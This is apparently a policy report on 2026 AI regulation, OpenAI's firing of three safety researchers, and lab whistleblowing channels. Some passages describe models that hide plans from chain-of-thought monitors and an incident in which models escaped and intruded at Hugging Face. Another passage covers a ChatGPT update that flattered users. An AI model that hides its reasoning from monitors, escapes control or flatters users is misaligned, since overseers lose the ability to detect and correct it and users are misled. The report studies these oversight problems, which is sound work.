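On the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill in the Senate, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It is a set of voluntary commitments, according to *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Two weeks earlier, Johnson had said that he and Trump were "summoning" AI leaders to the White House. The uproar over the insiders' warnings may have hastened the Accord, but the hacking incidents and the executives' appeals may have done so too.

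On 3 December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that minimum standards for companies' internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Auditors could show outsiders more of what happens inside the labs, but the July signatories had requested a way for the United States and China to slow down together, which auditors would not provide.

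*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
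| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Places government evaluators inside labs and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the letter, because it would let the government control the pace of development. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, wrote that many experts thought an explosion in AI abilities was plausible within two years. If they are right, the government could gain these powers shortly before the country needed them, or too late. An American law by itself would also not restrict labs in China.

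Trump could veto any of these bills, and his position remained uncertain. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (November 2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (November 2026).

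California had already gone further than Congress. Governor Gavin Newsom had signed two more AI safety bills by the week of Coxon's resignation, according to LaCasse, so the legislature had almost certainly worked on them before Coxon's warning. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations by 1 January 2028 to assess the risks of new frontier models. AB 1405 requires a public registry of AI auditors a year later. Neither bill includes the shutdown mechanism in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

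## Autumn 2026: OpenAI's dismissals and what internal reporting channels achieve

At the end of September 2026, three weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information. All three denied it, and Korbak said talking to outside investigators had been his job. The public evidence does not show who is right, but any lab that lets outsiders check its work could face a similar dispute.

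### What the three did at OpenAI

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can monitor this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something harmful. Korbak and Balesni led *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), written by researchers from several labs and institutes. The paper warned that the method was fragile, because a model trained in the wrong way might stop writing down what it was doing.

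Balesni worked across OpenAI on its commitments to keep models open to this kind of monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). He and Korbak also helped investigate the summer's breach at Hugging Face, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

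METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, got six days of access. Nolan noted that critics thought OpenAI had given METR too little time. But when Representative Greg Casar and dozens of other members of Congress asked OpenAI in August for more information about the breach, the company referred them to the METR and Redwood assessments, according to a follow-up letter from Casar's office. In September, Casar complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which he had also questioned, had been as open as he had asked (Rep. Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

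Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's research when there was no emergency. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let the grading software read some recent models' chains of thought during training. A model graded this way could learn to write reasoning that scores well and hides its plans. OpenAI published an analysis of whether this had damaged monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agreed with the analysis and invited people at other labs to send in similar documents. Redwood discussed the analysis with many OpenAI staff before publishing the review, to which Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt contributed substantially. Contact between OpenAI's safety staff and Redwood was therefore a normal part of the work.

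### From dismissal to open letter

*The Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. Korbak later said that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR.

Wang said OpenAI had given her a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had granted her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but the department never finished removing it.

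On 8 October the three posted a four-page letter on X, addressed to three of the company's oversight groups, including the board's Safety and Security Committee, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported. They denied leaking to *The Information*, which had reported concerns on 1 September about whether OpenAI could monitor its new Astra model. They also denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR.

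They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models and to keep a promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company. They worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or restricting its access. They also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company called the researchers' conduct a significant breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, but did not say what they were.

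Later in October, OpenAI was reported to have checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, had disappearing messages turned on (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The company suspected a leak of model designs, according to *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (Free Press Journal, 2026). Greenblatt and the three researchers have denied the allegation.

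OpenAI had reason to be nervous about spying. Shortly before the dismissals, an OpenAI engineer was arrested for allegedly bugging a room where executives met.

### What is known and what is disputed

| Subject | Agreed or reported | Disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for its audit | Whether he told METR anything he was not allowed to |
| Signal chats | OpenAI reportedly found disappearing messages turned on | What the messages contained |
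| Executive's email | Wang says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting | Whether she used it for anything else |
| *The Information* | It published concerns about monitoring Astra | Who its sources were |
| Motive | OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time | Whether their advocacy contributed |

Using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak. Someone passing on secrets would probably use them, but so do many people who value their privacy, and security specialists often recommend them. Once deleted, the messages can't prove that the researchers leaked designs or help clear their names.

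The reasons OpenAI reportedly gave are also quite different. Reading an executive's email without permission would be serious misconduct at any company, whether or not the employee worked on safety. Saying too much to an auditor the company had invited would be a matter of misjudging how much they were allowed to share. OpenAI called both a breach of trust, which makes it hard for colleagues to know what to avoid.

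The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, but Korbak could hardly have helped METR investigate the breach using only public facts. He presumably meant that he had shared nothing without authorisation. If so, the dispute may be about what OpenAI had authorised, and its outcome could depend on a few emails that outsiders have not seen.

Balesni believes that OpenAI dismissed them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". That is possible, but the public evidence for it is mostly timing. The three had been pressing for better monitoring and more outside scrutiny while the company was under investigation for security failures. OpenAI had also dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for an alleged leak in 2024, after he took a security memo to the board. Two similar cases are grounds for suspicion, but people who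 worry about safety are also more likely than most to talk to outside safety researchers, and so to break a rule against it.

OpenAI could do more to settle the matter without revealing secrets. It could let an independent lawyer read the file on the three researchers and state publicly which rules they had broken. It did something similar after the 2023 board crisis, when it hired a law firm to investigate and published a summary of the findings.

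### Twenty House Democrats write to Altman

Casar called the dismissals "outrageous" as soon as the press reported them. On 29 October he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman about the firing of what they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to continue OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

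The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. The lawmakers asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

OpenAI is not known to have replied publicly. The request about the pause seems to have come too late, because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October. The company announced other safeguards instead, including required reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and again before release.

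The signatories belonged to the minority party and could not force Altman to answer. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had more power, and in the week of the dismissals he issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks. But nobody has reported that he was investigating how the company treated its staff.

The three probably don't legally count as whistleblowers, at least for their outside contacts. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Nolan, explained that California protects staff who report to the government, to law enforcement or inside their company, but not those who go to private groups or the press. He knew of no law that would protect disclosures to an outside safety organisation, and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He withheld judgment on whether OpenAI had acted rightly.

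SB 53 could, however, protect arguments they made inside OpenAI. If one of the three had warned a manager about a danger that the law covers, and could show that the warning contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed that person anyway. None of them is known to have sued.

### Outside reviewers need confidential information

A lab's safety staff need outside reviewers because people who depend on the lab for pay and promotion may overlook its mistakes, or be overruled when they find them. Those reviewers need information that the lab keeps secret.

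Suppose a reviewer asks how often a lab's monitoring system fails to detect that a model is misbehaving. A researcher at the lab could answer "about one time in twenty" without revealing much. If the reviewer then asks why, the true answer may be that a new training method makes the model's reasoning shorter and harder to read, and that method may be the lab's most valuable secret. The researcher can refuse to explain, leaving the reviewer to take the lab's word for it, or she can explain and hope her managers agree that the reviewer needed to know.

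Balesni had apparently tried to solve this problem by removing sensitive details from documents before he shared them, but this left him to judge what was sensitive. *Bloomberg* reported that some of the information in OpenAI's investigation concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, which is useful both to an auditor investigating how a model escaped and to someone planning to steal one.

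Staff are at greater risk when a rule is broad and managers enforce it only sometimes. If twenty researchers talk to Redwood in similar ways and nobody objects, they will reasonably assume the company approves. A manager who later wants to remove one of them can easily find a violation. Even if the manager acts in good faith, the dismissal can discourage the other nineteen, because they can't tell which conversation led to it.

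Karl Koch, who founded AIWI, argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the dismissals showed why the government should not rely on labs to regulate themselves. He made this argument two weeks after the White House announced its voluntary Accord with the industry. Koch campaigns for whistleblowers, so his view is unsurprising, but the Accord does make the problem more pressing, because each company that hires outside auditors under it will need staff to do what Korbak did.

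The employer also has a good argument. If researchers could send model designs to any outside expert they trusted, as long as their motive was safety, a lab could not keep its designs from rivals or foreign governments for long. Aschenbrenner himself had complained that OpenAI's security was too weak. A lab also has to be able to dismiss people who break security rules, even if their views on safety are correct.

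Clearer rules would help both sides. A lab could give each employee who deals with an auditor a written list of what she may disclose, name someone who can approve additions within a day, and keep the messages in a system that the company and the auditor can both search. An employee who stayed within the list could not be dismissed for what she told the auditor, and the company would have much better evidence against anyone who used a private channel. The main drawback is that managers could read every exchange, so the system would work for audits but not for a researcher who wanted to tell METR that her managers were misleading it.

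AIWI offers a partial alternative called Third Opinion, which lets lab staff anonymously question outside experts without revealing confidential information. This might help a researcher decide whether a worry is serious, but is less useful when the worry depends on the confidential details.

### How the labs' own channels compare

Someone who can't safely talk to outsiders has to rely on her company's internal reporting channel. The four largest American labs have set theirs up differently from one another.

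| Company | Who receives a report | Anonymity | Route to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Compliance team | An anonymous line that the same team manages | Compliance can pass on a safety concern at its discretion |
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer, for breaches of its safety policy | Promised | The officer updates the board, and reports about the officer go to directors |
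| Google DeepMind | A manager, human resources or Google's ethics and compliance staff | Required by law for accounting complaints | The audit committee, for accounting complaints |
| Meta | A manager, human resources, company lawyers or a hotline | Required by law for accounting complaints | The audit committee, for accounting complaints |

Anthropic's entries come from its October 2024 safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It has the clearest provision for reports about the person who receives them. But the reporting process covered only breaches of the policy, so a researcher who thought the policy was too weak would have had nothing to report under it.

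Google and Meta mainly rely on general codes of conduct, which were written for problems such as bribery and harassment. Because both are listed companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also requires them to give staff a confidential and anonymous way to complain to the board's audit committee about accounting. The same duty now applies to Anthropic. A Google engineer who suspects the company has misstated its revenue therefore has a firmer right to reach the board than one who suspects a model is dangerous. SB 53 gives safety staff at the largest developers a similar right, but only for the dangers it covers.

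All four companies forbid retaliation. In a 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators noted that OpenAI's code of conduct for suppliers required strict non-retaliation policies and whistleblower channels, and asked whether OpenAI met that standard itself. How much these policies protect employees depends on how violations are judged, because a company that investigates its own dismissals will rarely find that it retaliated.

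Outside ratings measure companies' openness more than how well their reporting channels work. In its 2025 index of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only company that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Within a year, OpenAI had dismissed three researchers, who say the circumstances frightened their colleagues. Staff can learn from a detailed policy where to send a concern, but they also watch what happens to people who raise one.

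AIWI has asked the labs to publish figures on how their reporting channels are used, such as how many reports they receive, how long they take to answer and how many people complain of retaliation. None of the four labs is known to publish such figures for safety concerns. Without them, even the companies' own employees cannot tell whether a channel is busy and effective or nobody trusts it.

The reported phone inspection could make that trust harder to earn. An anonymous hotline protects an employee only if her employer can't identify her another way. If she thinks an investigator may ask to see her personal phone, she may avoid discussing the problem even with a friend.

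### Did warnings change what the companies did?

Months before the breach at Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Constantin found this account in the House Democrats' letter, which cited *The New York Times*. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered Casar's questions in August.

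The employees seem to have been right about the problem. On the day the lawmakers wrote, OpenAI announced that it had replayed the breach to test its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay exaggerates what earlier monitoring would have achieved, because engineers who already know what went wrong can build a monitor that catches it. But even a much worse monitor might have given staff a few hours to stop the test.

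The concern reached people with the power to act, and they decided that speed mattered more. OpenAI's reporting policy would probably not have changed the result, because when staff raise a safety concern, Compliance checks whether the right decision makers had enough information, and in this case they apparently did. The employees would have needed someone with the authority to overrule the executives, or at least to make them write down why they had accepted the risk.

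An internal safeguard can also fail because nobody tells the people who run it. In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo told *The New York Times* that the board learned of the test from reports that the chatbot was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used GPT-4. Warren and Trahan, two Democrats in Congress, pointed out in a 2024 letter to Altman that Microsoft reversed its position only after a former OpenAI employee spoke publicly.

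Staff also objected to the schedule for launching GPT-4o in May 2024, but OpenAI's leaders kept to the date, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024).

A year later OpenAI described a similar mistake itself. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively, and began withdrawing it within three days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. It had released the update anyway because automated tests and user trials looked good, and it called this the wrong decision. OpenAI promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely.

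That is the best-documented case of an internal concern changing how a lab releases its models. But OpenAI went ahead with the release despite the testers' doubts, and acted on those doubts only after millions of people had seen that the testers were right.

Two other candidates are weaker. OpenAI postponed ChatGPT's adult mode in March 2026 after Ryan Beiermeister and the company's outside advisers objected, but it had already dismissed her. In July 2025 it delayed releasing a model for anyone to download, saying it needed more safety tests, but nobody has shown that a report from staff prompted the delay.

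The public record probably makes internal channels look worse than they are. When a manager listens to an engineer and fixes a problem before release, neither has a reason to call a journalist. People whose warnings fail are more likely to resign, sue or talk to Congress. There could be dozens of successful objections for each one that became a scandal, but the labs have not published the records needed to check.

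### Evidence from other industries

Other companies have used hotlines for decades, so researchers can compare them. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained anonymised records from NAVEX Global, the largest supplier of hotline systems, covering more than 1.2 million reports by employees of listed American companies. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), they examined whether greater use of the systems was followed by more legal trouble or less.

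In a 2018 summary of their research, Welch and Stubben reported that a one-standard-deviation increase in the use of internal reporting hotlines was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the following three years and 20.4% less money paid in settlements. If the number of reports mainly reflected the amount of misconduct, companies with more reports should have had more lawsuits and paid more in settlements. The more likely explanation is that when employees trust the hotline, managers hear about problems while they are still cheap to fix.

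The study cannot prove that the hotlines prevented the lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and treat people better, and every company in the data had chosen to buy a reporting system. Most reports to corporate hotlines concern problems common enough to count, such as harassment, theft and disputes with managers. But an AI lab is trying to prevent events that may never have happened before, and it could go years without a lawsuit while its safety got worse. Still, if labs publish the figures AIWI wants, the finding suggests that a lab with very few reports should worry more than one with many.

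Research on people who expose fraud is less encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, resigned under pressure or lost significant responsibilities as a result. The sample leaves out cases that companies resolved quietly, so it describes what happens when internal reporting has already failed. Still, the finding helps explain why an employee might prefer a private conversation with someone like Greenblatt to a formal complaint.

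Aviation is a useful comparison because it changed who received the reports. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report unsafe incidents, and promised not to punish most of those who did. Many did not trust the FAA, which could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began to collect the reports instead. NASA removes names before anyone at the FAA sees the reports, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system has since received more than two million reports.

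An AI lab's staff could similarly report near misses to an outside body that had technical experts but no power to discipline them or their employer. Such reports might have revealed that several labs were failing to monitor their models during tests. They would have done less for the two employees who warned OpenAI's executives. Pilots mostly report unintended slips, which airlines also want to fix. OpenAI's executives had heard the objection and made a deliberate decision, and NASA's system gives nobody the power to reverse a decision like that.

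## What set apart the interventions that changed policy

A comparison of ten well-known interventions suggests that employers and lawmakers respond to different things. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring before the breach at Hugging Face. They were right, but their warning changed nothing. In 2023, OpenAI's staff got their chief executive reinstated in two days without offering any evidence.

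### Ten interventions compared

The table gives the highest outcome on the ladder that has a documented or at least plausible link to each intervention.

| Intervention | Demand | Evidence offered | Leverage | Highest outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven protest, 2018 | Drop a contract and ban warfare technology | The contract, then leaked documents | Engineers could leave or refuse work | Company concession | The contract was cheap to give up |
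| Extinction statement, 2023 | Make extinction risk a global priority | Signatories' reputations | Backing of lab leaders | Attention | Lab leaders were already meeting heads of government |
| Letter to reinstate Altman, 2023 | Bring back the chief executive | None | Nearly all staff threatened to join Microsoft | Company concession | Investors wanted the same thing |
| Shane Jones's complaints, 2024 | Withdraw an image generator | Prompts anyone could try | Press coverage | Changed safety practice | Microsoft adjusted its filters routinely |
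| Exit agreements, 2024 | Stop threatening vested equity | Signed contracts | Anger among serving staff | Bill | Grassley had long championed whistleblowers |
| Right to Warn letter, 2024 | Let staff warn outsiders | Almost none | Endorsements from famous scientists | Law | California's bill already had a whistleblower clause |
| Former staff against OpenAI's restructuring, 2025 | Keep the nonprofit in control | First-hand accounts of promises | Two attorneys general who could sue | Company concession | Both officials were already examining the plan |
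| Google and OpenAI staff letter on military AI, 2026 | Refuse two military uses | The Pentagon's public demands | Numbers only | Company concession | Customers were complaining too |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | Prepare tools for slowing AI | The labs' own forecasts | Backing of OpenAI and Anthropic | Attention | The breach at Hugging Face |
| Coxon's resignation, 2026 | No specific policy | Colleagues' agreement | An audience of millions | Attention | The breach, and bills that already existed |

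Jones reached the top of the ladder because Microsoft blocked some prompts. That change was tiny, but the ladder ranks outcomes by kind rather than size.

### What moved employers

Researchers put the most pressure on an employer when they credibly threatened to leave. This worked for OpenAI's staff in 2023 and, in a weaker form, for Google's Maven protesters, but not for Timnit Gebru, who made the threat alone. It doesn't work on Congress, which loses nothing when a researcher quits.

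Low cost to the company explains which demands succeeded better than narrowness does, although narrow demands do seem to have done better than broad ones. OpenAI could delete its exit terms, Google could let its Maven contract lapse and Microsoft could block a few prompts without losing much money. Zoë Hitzig's proposals about advertising in ChatGPT were just as specific, but OpenAI kept the advertisements. The staff who wrote about military AI asked for only two limits, but those could have lost their employers Pentagon contracts. Altman's return is the exception, because three directors lost their seats over it, but the threat behind that demand was large enough to win it.

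Evidence that outsiders could check helped most when a company could otherwise have denied the story, as with OpenAI's exit terms and Jones's image prompts. But the Right to Warn signatories published almost no evidence, and theirs is the only intervention in the table linked to a law.

### What moved lawmakers

The Right to Warn letter came out while California was considering a bill that could enact its request. A pending bill helps, but it isn't enough to secure a law. Around 120 lab employees supported SB 1047, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill was a year old when Jacob Coxon resigned, and it still hasn't passed. A pending bill also makes it harder to credit insiders with a law, because someone wrote it before they spoke. They may have more influence over details, such as SB 1047's whistleblower clause, which was widened after the letter.

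Support from an employer brings access to officials, but it usually means making a weaker request. Lab leaders signed the extinction statement and *Pacing the Frontier*, neither of which required them to do anything. An employer can also agree with a critic without changing what it does. According to paddo's blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), Dario Amodei wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" and then published a plan to keep building.

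Coxon's lost equity and his colleagues' support made him more credible, but neither gave a senator specific provisions to put in a bill. Mrinank Sharma also gave up a senior job, and no known policy change followed.

A recent incident may do more to change policy. Hawley and Blumenthal cited hacking by AI agents when they pressed for a vote. However, the Maven protest and the exit-agreement disclosures both succeeded without a recent incident to cite.

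### What ten cases cannot settle

Ten cases are too few to show which mix of the eight factors works best, because eight factors, each either present or absent, can combine in 256 ways. The cases can still disprove a simple claim, such as that insiders always need documents. They are also the famous cases, so they leave out quiet successes and most of the people who were ignored. Within seven weeks in 2026, OpenAI disclosed the breach, lab staff published their letter and Coxon resigned, so nobody can cleanly separate the effects of these events on Congress.

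The fraud study by Dyck and colleagues avoided part of the selection problem by starting from the frauds instead of the whistleblowers. In an early version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007) credited employees with 19% of cases, industry regulators with 16%, auditors and the media with 14% each, and the SEC with 6%. People whose job was to look for fraud found only a little over a third of it, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, NBER's *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*

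A similar study of AI would start from known safety failures. Hugging Face caught the intruding models itself, users noticed that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, and a former employee told reporters about the GPT-4 test in India. Three examples are too few to calculate percentages, but they show that some failures become known without a whistleblower.

Dyck and colleagues also found that money helps explain why employees expose fraud, while the hope of a better reputation is generally a weak motive, except for journalists covering large cases. The SEC pays some whistleblowers, but no similar award exists for reporting a dangerous AI model. Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon risked money to speak out, so they are probably unusual. Colleagues who would need a financial reason to do the same may have stayed quiet.

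### The atomic scientists

The people who built the atomic bomb tried to change policy twice, and failed the first time. In July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Leo Szilard and 70 colleagues at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman to try to stop the United States from using the bomb on Japan. Neither Truman nor the Secretary of War saw the *Szilard Petition* (Szilard, 1945) before the first bomb fell. The project was secret, so the scientists could not publish their views and depended on officials to pass them on.

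General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, then looked for a way to punish Szilard. He wrote to Winston Churchill's scientific adviser to find out whether Szilard had given the British classified information, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, but found nothing he could use.

In October Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic energy. Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi found the bill acceptable, but many scientists at the Chicago and Oak Ridge laboratories did not, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They objected to military control and wanted to exchange research freely again now that the war was over. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported at the time that a House committee "flooded with scientists' protests" had begun to overhaul the bill.

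Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill. Senator Brien McMahon held daily hearings and, on 20 December 1945, introduced a replacement bill that put civilians in charge. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it and complained that its security was weak and that civilians would have custody of the weapons. The Senate passed the bill in June 1946, and Truman signed it that August as the Atomic Energy Act.

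The Federation of Atomic Scientists, the campaigners' own organisation, claims in *Our History* that it was instrumental in this. It has an interest in saying so, but the Y-12 National Security Complex, a government site at Oak Ridge, also lists scientists among the bill's opponents, along with several legislators.

By October 1945 the public knew about the bomb and admired the scientists who had built it, and those scientists had a specific bill to oppose. Their first aim was also to stop that bill, which is easier in Congress than passing one. Even so, they got only part of what they wanted. The Act kept much atomic research secret, with the death penalty for the worst breaches, and the Federation never achieved its larger goal of international control.

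### Frances Haugen and Facebook

Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had far better evidence than most AI insiders. In 2021 she released hundreds of internal documents (The Hill, *A year after bombshell Facebook disclosure*). According to one slide, cited by Brookings, 32% of teenage girls said Facebook-owned Instagram made them feel worse when they already felt bad about their bodies.

Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen testified to Congress, and her disclosures drew Senator Richard Blumenthal to the issue. He and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, drafted the Kids Online Safety Act in 2022, according to the CT Mirror. A second Facebook whistleblower, Arturo Béjar, testified in 2023 that the company had not taken his concerns seriously either (CT Mirror, 2023). The Senate passed a version of the bill by 91 votes to 3 the next year, but it did not become law.

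Blumenthal and Blackburn reintroduced their bill in 2025 with more than 75 co-sponsors. In March 2026 a House committee voted 28 to 24, along party lines, to approve a package containing its own version of the bill, Fortune (2026) reported. The same week, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill extending online privacy protections from children under 13 to everyone under 17. By June that bill had stalled in the House, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2026).

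States acted sooner, and within a year of the disclosures California adopted a children's design code modelled on a British one from 2020. But *Wave of Federal "Online Safety" Legislation Hits Congress* (Sieff, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) described five years of state online safety rules as "largely failed". Courts have blocked several of them for restricting speech. Rules on testing AI models are probably less open to that objection, because they do not limit what people can read or post.

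Haugen had documents, a corroborating witness and a bill with sponsors from both parties, but nearly five years later there was still no federal law. One difference from 1945 is that Congress had to decide then who would run the atomic programme in peacetime, whereas Facebook could carry on if Congress did nothing.

The same difference helps explain some of the AI cases. Google had to decide whether to renew its Maven contract, and OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to sue over its restructuring. Senators Grassley and Coons may have had this in mind when they attached whistleblower protections to the annual defence bill. But a forced decision doesn't guarantee a good result. Google and OpenAI also had to answer the Pentagon in early 2026, but their staff won little more than better wording in one contract.

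### Did the warnings change public opinion?

YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. It asked 12 days after the date on the pause letter (YouGov, 2023) and again that November (YouGov, 2023). YouGov (2025) gives two later results.

| Poll | Insider warnings shortly before | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Few from leading labs, though the pause letter was in the news | 46% |
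| November 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton's resignation and the extinction statement | 43% |
| March 2025 | Steven Adler's announcement that he had left OpenAI | 37% |
| June 2025 | *AI 2027* | 43% |

If the 2023 warnings raised concern, the effect had faded by November. Concern could have jumped before the first poll, which was taken after the pause letter.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the pause letter, the extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about extinction came last in every demographic group. The test was meant to find messages that would mobilise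 people, not to measure what people believe.

The public was worried about AI before Coxon resigned, and polls show it was still worried afterwards. In late September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival. It also found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, as reported in Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In May, well before the breach, 71% thought AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in September, but the two numbers come from different pollsters, so they don't show a fall. Coxon may have made people care more about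 a view they already held, but none of these polls measured that.

The closest thing to a test of insiders' warnings came from focus groups that summer. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes how participants reacted to a script in favour of AI safety rules. The first version, in late July, cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Amodei. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. In August the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had not heard about, and the script became much more persuasive.

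Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and focus groups are small. In addition, the warnings came from executives, whom people may trust less than an engineer who has just resigned. Still, the result suggests that a real event can persuade people who dismiss a warning.

People who know little about the subject seem easiest to persuade. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Of those with little prior familiarity, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. Among self-described experts, none raised it and 20% lowered it. People who attend such an event aren't typical, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted. No researcher seems to have tested the same warning on randomly assigned groups, attributing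 it to a lab employee for one group, an executive for another and an outside scientist for a third.

### Feeding hype and the race

An intervention can also make things worse, because someone who warns that AI will soon be powerful enough to kill everyone is also telling investors and generals that it will soon be powerful. The best evidence for this worry is what some insiders did after leaving their labs. Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI partly over safety and built one of its strongest competitors, and Leopold Aschenbrenner invested billions of dollars in the industry he had warned about.

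Both examples concern people who started businesses, though. Investors who bought shares because of an open letter are much harder to find, since revenue and test results already showed how fast the models were improving. The warnings haven't made the companies popular either. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted independent safety standards even if those standards slowed development.

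### Hardening party lines

In 2023, conservatives were at least as worried about AI as liberals. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by Business Insider, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters thought AI posed a risk to civilisation. By 2026, liberals were more worried. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals worried about extinction had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had gone from 45% to 44%. That September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

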